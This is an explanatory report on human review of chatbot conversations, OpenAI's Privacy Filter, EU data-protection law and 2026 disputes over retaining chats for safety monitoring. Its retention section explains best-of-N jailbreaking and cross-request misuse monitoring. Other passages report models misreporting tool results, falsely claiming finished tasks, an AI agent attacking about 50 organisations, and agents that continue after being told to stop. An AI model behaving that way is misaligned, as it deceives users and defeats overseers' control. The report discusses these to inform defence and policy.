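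Two ChatGPT users soon filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI will presumably cite the help page in its defence. In Europe, the company may also have to show that it told people early enough. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them.

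Google is more direct, telling users in its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats. In 2025 its Gemini privacy notice warned that Google could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history, though it disconnected the chats from the account first.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who switch the model-improvement setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Some of these users opted in only by pressing "Accept", because Anthropic's 2025 pop-up showed the switch already on. Anthropic explains the setting mostly in its Privacy Center, a help site outside the chat window.

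Meta had faced similar reports a year earlier that contractors saw personal details in conversations with its chatbots. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said it limited what contractors saw but allowed those working on personalisation to see some personal information.

### What the Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter strips personal information from conversations before reviewers see them. In April 2026, the company released a version that anyone can download. According to its model card, a document that describes how a model works and where it fails, Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of detail: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords (OpenAI, 2026).

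The filter labels each word or part of a word, using the text on both sides as context, then joins neighbouring labels so that it can mask a full name or address at once. It replaces a name with a placeholder such as "private person" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

On a large set of artificial examples, the filter found 98% of the text it should have masked. If a chat contained ten identifying details and the filter had an independent 98% chance of catching each, there would still be an 18% chance that it missed at least one.

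OpenAI also ran harder tests with short English sentences in which a clue such as "this is my home landline number" came before the personal detail, came after it, or was missing. The table shows the share of these details that the filter found.

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
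| Postal addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The results for addresses may exaggerate how much a reader would see. Elsewhere in the model card, OpenAI gives a figure of 95.6% for what appear to be the same English sentences with the clue first, but doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may include details that the filter hid but mislabeled. On the same test in 11 other languages, the filter found between 71.5% and 82.1%, so people who write in Turkish or Indonesian probably get less protection than people who write in English.

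These figures also describe the public version. In its announcement, OpenAI says that it uses a fine-tuned version internally, meaning one it has trained further. Further training on a tenth of the available examples raised the share of personal details the filter found in artificial medical consultations and legal questions from 79.5% to 96.0%. OpenAI has not published results for the version it uses on ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much personal information reaches the reviewers. Many chats are short, and OpenAI says the filter makes more mistakes when it has little context, especially in short texts.

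### When the story identifies the writer

A perfect score on all eight kinds of detail would still not make a conversation anonymous. Imagine that someone writes this to ChatGPT:

"I'm Helen Marsh, the only vet on our island. My husband runs the ferry. Last month I put down the wrong dog, and the owner, who chairs the council, still doesn't know."

The filter would replace "Helen Marsh" and might change nothing else. Any reader from the island would know who wrote it, and a stranger could probably find out if the memory summary mentioned Orkney. The dog's owner, who never used ChatGPT, is just as easy to identify.

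OpenAI writes that the filter, by design, often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) points out that a sentence with no obvious identifier can still reveal someone when read together with the text around it. Software could delete the island, the ferry, the dog and the council too, but then nobody could judge whether ChatGPT had given Helen good advice, because her problem depends on those details.

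Most reviewers presumably have no interest in identifying anyone, and a contractor on another continent is unlikely to know any vets in Orkney. But the text may not stay with the reviewer. Cox's report relied on real prompts that had reached a journalist, so at least some conversations got out of OpenAI's control. That leak served the public by telling users about something they had not understood, but another leak might not. Li's work on Anthropic's published interviews shows that an AI model can now easily trace some redacted text to its author.

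### The voice recordings of 2019

Seven years earlier, users of voice assistants had similarly learned that people were listening to some of their recordings. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to and transcribe Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, including 153 in which nobody appeared to have addressed the assistant. Later that month an Apple contractor told the *Guardian* that people checking Siri's responses regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

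All three companies changed their rules within months. Amazon added a setting that let users opt out of human review. Google paused its reviews, then said it would include only people who had confirmed that they wanted it to store their audio. Apple, which went furthest, suspended its programme in August 2019, apologised, and brought it back that autumn for users who opted in, with only its own employees listening. It also stopped keeping recordings by default, but kept using computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri.

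The lawsuits took much longer. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025, which offered people up to $20 for each device. Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided whether using contractors in this way was lawful. Alexa users are also suing Amazon, and in July 2025 a judge in Seattle let them proceed as a nationwide class.

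The 2019 cases were worse than Project Lily in one respect, because many of the recordings began by accident, when an assistant misheard something as its name. The people recorded didn't know they were using the product, whereas ChatGPT's users typed their messages on purpose. But a voice clip usually lasted a few seconds, while a ChatGPT reviewer may get an entire conversation about someone's marriage, plus a summary of other things that person has discussed.

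Apple's change is the most useful precedent because Siri users can now decide separately whether to let people listen to their recordings, and can refuse and still use Siri. OpenAI still includes human review in a general setting about improvement, and users have to work out what that setting covers. However, Apple made its change after the contractors' work had become public, and OpenAI has been able to see how that turned out.

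### Why developers want human readers

Developers could avoid much of this by having AI models do all the grading, but someone has to check whether the grader is right. The Privacy Filter's model card gives an example. OpenAI suspected that its test data had mistakes in it, so it asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether details were personal when the filter had masked them but the test's creators had not labelled them. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, so OpenAI accepted the model's judgement on about 10,000 others. It then tried the reverse, asking GPT-5.4 about details that the creators had labelled but the filter had not masked. The model agreed with people only 85% of the time, and OpenAI did not use its answers.

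Without the human check, the company would have had no good reason to trust one set of answers and reject the other. The grader in OpenAI's replay tests needs the same kind of check, since it can miss a model's lies. Testing it on artificial conversations with known lies can expose some of these errors. But a grader that does well on invented lies may still do badly on the ones that occur in practice, and somebody has to read real conversations to find out.

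This justifies less reading of chats than Project Lily seems to involve. Agreement on all 100 cases in a sample suggests an error rate below about 3%. OpenAI's check also used artificial text, so no user's privacy was at stake. Anthropic used similarly small samples to check Clio's summaries and its disempowerment ratings. Developers could get samples of that size from volunteers.

Cox describes contractors reading "a massive stream" of prompts to improve ChatGPT's replies. Teaching a model what a good answer sounds like is a different task from checking a grader, and it requires many more ratings. A developer also has more alternatives to reading users' chats when training a model this way. Contractors could rate conversations they had themselves, or ones that other people had sold or donated. Replies to invented problems might be less revealing, since people who write prompts for money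 don't write like someone who is frightened. That hardly matters for condescension and emojis, but it matters more for sycophancy, because the dangerous cases tend to involve people who badly want the chatbot to agree with them.

### What reading does to the reader

Project Lily's reviewers were there to decide whether replies sounded too much like AI, not to deal with self-harm, but anyone who reads enough ordinary conversations will come across it. If one conversation in a thousand came from someone thinking about suicide, a reviewer who read 50 a day would see one about every four working weeks. The reviewer would not know who the person was and would probably never learn what happened next.

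Similar work has harmed other people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide to help OpenAI build a safety filter. Several said the work had left them mentally scarred. Project Lily's reviewers presumably saw much less of this material and earned far more, though the higher pay would not have prevented distress.

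A developer can let reviewers skip a conversation without giving a reason, limit their hours, and pay for counselling. It also needs to give them a way to report an emergency to someone who can act on it, which is difficult if the developer has cut the link between the conversation and the account. Cutting that link protects users from curious reviewers, so a developer that keeps it would have to store it where reviewers can't reach it.

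### What would answer the complaint

A better filter would protect users, but it would not address their main complaint, that they didn't know people were reading their chats. OpenAI could notify them with a sentence about human readers beside the model-improvement switch, as Google has done in Gemini. A separate switch for human review, off by default, would be much closer to consent than notice alone.

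The usual objection to opt-in consent is that the people who agree are not typical users. This objection is weak for ratings of tone, since a condescending answer to a willing user is probably much like one to anybody else. It is more serious for replies to people in crisis, who may be less likely to share. A developer could ask for those conversations one at a time, after the crisis has passed, and show users exactly what a reviewer would see. Users could then remove anything they wanted to keep private, or decline to share any of it.

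OpenAI could make some improvements without asking anyone. It could leave out the memory summary unless a rating needed it. It could also use its existing distress classifiers to keep the most painful conversations away from general contractors, which would spare both users and reviewers. Someone would still need to check ChatGPT's responses in those conversations, and the clinicians OpenAI has already worked with are better qualified to do it.

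## Italy's ChatGPT case and European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, requires companies to have a legal justification for every use they make of personal data, including research they fund themselves. National regulators can fine companies that break the law or order them to stop. Italy's regulator did both to OpenAI over ChatGPT, but a court later annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Much about how the GDPR applies to safety research on stored chats therefore remains open to argument.

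### The 2023 ban

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The bug had prompted the investigation, but the Garante also suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

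On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). OpenAI had to explain its training in a notice that people could read before signing up. It could no longer justify training by its contract with users and had to rely on their consent or its "legitimate interests" instead. If it chose legitimate interests, it had to give users an easy way to object. Other conditions covered age checks, the rights of people who had never used ChatGPT, and an information campaign in the Italian media.

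OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis, and ChatGPT returned about a month after the ban. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age checks within weeks. OpenAI told the Garante that users could already opt out by contacting its support staff, but accepted that it had offered non-users no such option until the Garante intervened.

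### What the fine was for

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million.

| Finding | Fine |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training before launch, poor information for users and others, and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the bug to the Garante | €320,000 |

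The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had settled on any legal basis before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, since the company completed the first draft of its assessment on 24 February 2023. The Garante did not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for training on chats, and left that question to the Irish regulator.

The finding about what OpenAI told users matters more for safety research. OpenAI pointed out that its privacy policy mentioned improving and developing its services. The Garante replied that ordinary users would not connect "improvement" with training a new kind of AI, or "research" with research on AI. OpenAI also pointed to a pop-up, in place since launch, warning that AI trainers might review conversations. The Garante welcomed such additional notices but held that the privacy policy itself must contain the information. By that reasoning, OpenAI's 2026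 disclosure of its human readers on a help page would not have been enough.

OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and appealed. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023.

### Why the court annulled it

When a company has its main European office in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads any case that affects people in several countries. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT launched, so each national regulator could act alone. The company set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante adopted its decision.

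The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled on 18 March 2026 that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland. The Garante had transferred its concerns about continuing infringements but kept those it considered complete before February 2024. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The Board had written that the question of changing regulators "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". It added that under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine an infringement to find out who was allowed to examine it.

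OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including to the findings on legal basis and transparency, but the court did not consider them. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the court's reasoning about jurisdiction is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement when a product launches. The Irish regulator could still fill this gap. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the open questions, though the court set no timetable.

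The ban probably did more for users than the fine, because OpenAI had to change its product to return to the Italian market. Ireland's regulator has also got results without fines. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, a pause that lasted nearly a year, and it went to court to make X stop using such posts to train Grok. Those plans were public, but a developer can study stored chats internally. It may have to write a risk assessment first, but it has to consult the regulator only if it can't reduce a high risk. The regulator may therefore learn of a study only if the company publishes it.

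### Is a chat without a name still personal data?

To see how the GDPR applies, suppose a developer wants to measure how often its model produces false claims of having finished a task. It plans to take 500,000 stored chats from European users, remove names and account numbers, and use software to flag possible cases. Employees will then read 200 of the flagged chats to check the software.

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so the developer might hope that removing the names puts the study outside it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could match the codes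 to people. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told them.

The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but the court interprets the two laws in the same way. It decided three points that matter for chats:

- A personal opinion is information about the person who holds it, because it expresses their thinking.
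- Coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.
- The duty to tell people about recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether *that organisation* can identify them, not on whether the recipient can.

The developer in the example still has the original chats, so it can probably match the edited copies to accounts, and the GDPR continues to apply to it. A contractor who received only the edited copies might have a stronger argument that the text is anonymous. But as Constantin points out in connection with Project Lily, the developer would still have to inform users even if the contractor could not identify them.

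Even if the developer destroyed the originals, a story in a chat could still identify its writer. Under European law, whether text is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, considering their cost, the time they take and the technology available. Li showed that AI models can already trace some redacted interviews quickly and cheaply, so less text is likely to count as anonymous in future. Removing names is itself a use of personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis for it whatever happens afterwards.

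### Which legal basis?

The GDPR offers six legal bases, of which three are realistic for this study: consent, contract and legitimate interests.

Consent would be the clearest legal basis, but it has to be a free, specific and active choice. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as valid consent, so leaving a switch set to "On" by default, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, would probably not count either. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

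A contract justifies only the processing that a company needs to deliver what it promised. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this strictly, asking whether the company could provide the main service without the processing. A chatbot can answer a question without anyone studying the conversation later. A developer could argue that users are paying for a safe chatbot, but that reasoning would make almost any research part of the contract.

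That leaves legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI claims for research in the August 2026 version of its European privacy policy. The table shows the bases it gives for related activities. The last column reflects the GDPR's general right to object, which does not apply to processing based on a contract, a legal obligation or someone's vital interests.

| What OpenAI does | Legal basis it claims | General right to object? |
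|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts, and analyses usage data for reliability and safety | Contract | No |
| Improves its models and conducts research | Legitimate interests of OpenAI, third parties and "broader society" | Yes |
| Prevents fraud and misuse | A legal obligation, or else legitimate interests | Only under legitimate interests |
| Protects users and others from harm | A legal obligation, or else legitimate interests; vital interests in cases such as alerts about a teenager's safety | Only under legitimate interests |

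Whether users can object depends on which of these rows the work falls under. If OpenAI searched chats for deceptive model outputs, it would presumably call this research, and users could object. If it searched the same chats for scammers, it might claim a legal obligation for some of the work, and users could not object to that part. A single project can involve both kinds of work, as when OpenAI's search for distressed users turned up a possible romance scam.

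### The three-part test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that users' interests and rights do not outweigh it.

The developer should pass the first part easily. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that even a purely commercial interest can qualify, and finding out whether a product deceives its users is a stronger interest than most.

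Studying users' conversations is necessary only if the developer could not reach its goal equally well by less intrusive means. WildChat is a poor substitute because false claims about finished work often involve tools, where forecasts based on it were weakest. A sample of the developer's own users who had agreed to take part would be a stronger alternative. The developer would have to explain why volunteers' chats would give the wrong answer, for instance because volunteers give the model easier tasks.

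The developer also needs to justify the number of chats it uses. GPT-5.4 misreported the results of its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, sampling one reply from each of 50,000 chats would give about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Using 500,000 chats would require a further reason, such as comparing languages or looking for a rarer kind of lie.

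The balance between the two sides is harder to predict. In the developer's favour, the study changes nothing for users, software does nearly all the reading, and the published result is a percentage. Against it, the chats may be intimate, some users may be children, and few users expect to be studied. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given how much data Facebook combined and how little its users expected this. A developer could answer that it is checking its own model's replies, whereas Facebook was tracking people across other websites. That is a real difference, but people may tell a chatbot things they would never post on Facebook.

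### What Opinion 28/2024 adds

The European Data Protection Board applied this three-part test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing and running AI models, and gave a conversational assistant and better detection of security threats as examples of interests that may qualify. It did not approve any company's practice, and regulators have to work through all three parts in each case.

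The Board also listed measures that can tip the balance in a developer's favour, such as replacing identifying details, leaving time between collecting data and using it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. But a statement in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect what it describes. This weakens the case of a developer that relies mainly on having told users about "research".

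Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order corrective measures, including deletion of the model. This gives developers another reason to prefer replays to training. However, the Board did not examine health data or the reuse of data for a new purpose, two of the most difficult issues for safety research.

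### Is a company's safety work scientific research?

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect data for specific purposes and not use it later in a way incompatible with them. Users type prompts to get answers, so a study of the model's honesty may be a new purpose. The developer can argue that the study is closely related to the original purpose. It can also use an exception for scientific research, which the GDPR does not treat as incompatible if the researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89. Under those safeguards, researchers must use no more data than they need, and must use data that doesn't identify anyone if the work can be done with it. They may also keep personal data, including chats first collected for another purpose, for longer than usual if they use it solely for research, archiving or statistics.

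A company that calls a project research still has to respect users' other rights, and the safer reading of the law is that the study also needs its own legal basis. But the label is useful enough that companies have a reason to apply it broadly.

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under its preamble, the term should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company laboratory can qualify. The European Data Protection Supervisor took a stricter view in a preliminary opinion in 2020. It said researchers should follow the methods and ethical standards of their field, including standards on informed consent and independent oversight, and should aim to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests. US research rules use a similar test, based on whether a study is meant to produce generalizable knowledge.

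Some developers' projects are much closer to this standard than others. In its replay study, OpenAI used a clear method, registered its forecasts publicly and reported results that made the method look worse. But it reported no outside ethics review, and the study also helped it prepare a product for release. Project Lily, in which contractors marked down emojis and condescension, looks like ordinary product improvement. Searching for people to ban is enforcement, even if a safety team does it with the same software.

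Developers can fairly say that publishing how often models deceive people benefits everybody, including users of rival products, and that drug companies also do science while hoping to profit from it. Critics can reply that drug companies need approval from ethics committees to experiment on people, while an AI developer usually approves its own studies and can leave embarrassing results unpublished. A sensible test would be whether the developer wrote down the question and method beforehand, let someone independent review them, and committed to publishing the result. Many safety studies could meet this test without much delay, and the rest could still be done under the ordinary rules.

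### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion, politics and a few other subjects. A company can't use this information unless a listed exception applies, and having a legitimate interest is not one of them.

A sample of 500,000 chats will certainly contain such information. The Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the category includes facts that someone can infer, such as a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In the Facebook case, it added that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under Article 9 if the company collected the data together and can't separate the items.

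The developer could argue that it isn't looking for health information, and it could filter out medical chats before the study begins. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, even though they included some sensitive data. But that decision came from an urgent hearing and was not final, and it concerned public posts rather than private conversations. Explicit consent would solve the problem. Otherwise the developer could try the exception for scientific research, but that requires a basis in EU or national law, and the conditions vary by country.

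Filtering does not help when the sensitive information is the subject of the study. When OpenAI counted users with possible signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, it was deliberately drawing conclusions about their health. Article 9's exception for vital interests applies only when the person cannot give consent, so it might cover an emergency but not three months of emotional labels. The law is therefore strictest about the research that could do the most to protect people in crisis. A developer could reasonably object, but people in crisis also have the most to lose if a label is wrong or leaks.

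### Telling users and letting them object

Article 13 requires a company to tell people, when it collects their data, what it will use the data for, on which legal basis, and who or what kinds of organisation will receive it. If the company later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it has to tell them before it starts. It has to do this even if it has a very large number of users to contact, because the exception for disproportionate effort covers only data that a company got from someone other than the person the data is about. That could include information about a friend or relative whom a user mentions, but not information that users typed about themselves.

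OpenAI tells European users in its privacy policy that it may use their data to "conduct research", and gives developing new features as an example. Elsewhere it explains that training on chats can make its models safer. The policy is much clearer about training than the one the Garante criticised in 2023, but it says little about what the research involves. It also lists the kinds of outside companies that may handle personal data, from web hosts to "support and safety services". OpenAI could argue that this list, together with the policy's general reference to service providers, covers contractors who rate replies, but a user could object that the wording doesn't make clear that a person might read their chats.

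When a company relies on legitimate interests to use people's data, they can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A developer would struggle to show such grounds for our study, because losing one person's chats would barely affect the result. Users can also object to the use of their data in scientific research, unless the researcher needs it for a task in the public interest. National law may limit this right.

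The right is of little use once a developer has cut the link between a chat and an account, so the developer should offer the choice before removing names. The simplest way is a setting that lets users refuse research use of their chats without giving a reason. OpenAI already offers a similar setting for training.

### Proposed changes in the EU, and Britain's new law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes the proposed changes to the GDPR as an attempt to reduce legal uncertainty for AI developers. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree before the amendments become law, and in June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open.

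Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already changed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026.

| Question | GDPR (2018) | Commission's 2025 proposal | UK law after the 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scientific research? | Not defined in the articles; the preamble favours a broad meaning | Work that adds to society's knowledge and wellbeing and follows ethical standards; it may also serve a commercial interest | Anything that can "reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not |
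| Must a company tell users before reusing their own data for research? | Yes | Not if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Not if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Can AI developers rely on legitimate interests? | Yes, if they pass the three-part test | Yes, stated explicitly; the balancing test remains, and users can object without giving a reason | Yes, with the test; no balancing for a short list of purposes, such as detecting crime |
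| What about stray health data in AI development? | Needs an Article 9 exception | New exception, if the developer tries to avoid such data and removes what it finds | No special exception for AI |

The Commission's proposal would help the developer in our example with medical details that turn up incidentally, but it would help much less with a study designed to find suicidal users. The proposal's ethical requirement could also be useful if regulators took it to mean independent review. The exemption from telling users is harder to defend for chatbots, because a developer can easily message all its users.

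The Commission also wants to amend the GDPR to say that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the proposed wording, arguing that it went beyond what the Court of Justice had decided and would narrow the meaning of personal data. If the amendment became law, developers could more easily claim that de-identified chats fall outside the GDPR once they reach a contractor or an outside researcher.

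The British definition of research is the broadest of the three and would probably cover most published safety studies. But British law doesn't let researchers use the research rules to make decisions about particular people, except in approved medical research. A company could not rely on those rules to search chats for a model's mistakes and then ban the users it came across. EU lawmakers could copy this useful separation between research and decisions about individuals. For now, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for data from the EU, and its American company is responsible for data from Britain.

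### Waiting for Ireland

Ireland's regulator is now the most likely source of a ruling on OpenAI's use of European chats. Critics doubt it will move quickly. In January 2025 an EU court ruled that the regulator had to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta. The campaign group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. Many of those fines are still under appeal.

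The regulator has put more effort into advising companies. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, includes observations on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and collecting no more data than necessary. Such advice can improve a project before it starts, but a published, reasoned decision on a real study would do more to settle whether "research" in a privacy policy is specific enough or whether safety work can outweigh users' privacy. ChatGPT also faces tougher duties under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August.

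On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that it had been in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. Agents make most of these legal questions harder. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from dozens of other people, who have never seen the developer's privacy policy and have no account through which to object.

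## Keeping conversations for safety monitoring, and who else can reach them

Developers also store conversations to catch people misusing their models. In 2026 this practice brought Anthropic into conflict with some of its largest customers, who had contracts for zero data retention. Under such a contract, the developer stores no prompts or replies after processing a request. Software still checks each request as it arrives, and there are exceptions to the ban on storage. OpenAI, for instance, keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report them.

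### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required the company to keep all prompts and replies from both models for at least 30 days, even when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that this overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated, with no opt-out. Those businesses could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

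Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the model's defences. If the defences have a 99.5% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who sends 500 variations still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92). A filter that examines each request separately cannot connect them, but one that can compare them might close the account after 20 attempts, when the attacker's chance of success would be only about 10%.

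An attack like this can be over within an hour, so it is a better reason to keep conversations briefly than to keep them for a month. The case for 30 days depends more on slow operations such as espionage and extortion. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organisations handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

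The original rule, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees open a stored conversation only if the company had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations in software that blocked copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything except safety. It would delete the text after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required it to keep it.

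By July the wording was looser. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* said that human review could happen only through a "controlled access path", and gave content flagged for potential harm as an example. It no longer included the word "serious" or the sentence about copying and downloading. The controls may not have changed, but customers could no longer cite the stricter description. Anthropic could also keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

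Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. Microsoft restricted its use internally (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose business as a result, especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

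### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it previewed a system that would look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. It works roughly like this:

1. **Storage.** The prompts and replies stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not.
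2. **Review.** Software compares related requests and looks for signs of misuse, or of an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
3. **Signal.** If the software finds something, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert.
4. **Decision.** OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the text even then, though the customer can choose to send it to them.

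OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from an ordinary security engineer, but together they may point to an attack. An engineer could also have asked both for ordinary reasons. The system protects privacy least when the software wrongly flags a customer, because that customer may have to hand over the conversations to clear its name.

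The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout in September and publish a technical paper alongside it.

### Anthropic's retreat

The day after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas wrote on X that the company had been working on something similar with more than 100 customers. The Stack quotes him as saying that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". Anthropic officially announced the work on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company still argued that monitoring needs stored data, but accepted that the data could be kept in the customer's own cloud account.

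Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of a customer's traffic for stolen passwords and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Customers can separately turn on storage in their own account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

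The company had consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Banks and law firms told it that rules often restrict who may see their information, so anyone who checks an alert must be one of their own employees.

Anthropic opened the system as a public beta in late November, which Bonifacic (2026) also reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies and that the customer's security team can retrieve. Pogorelec adds that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic.

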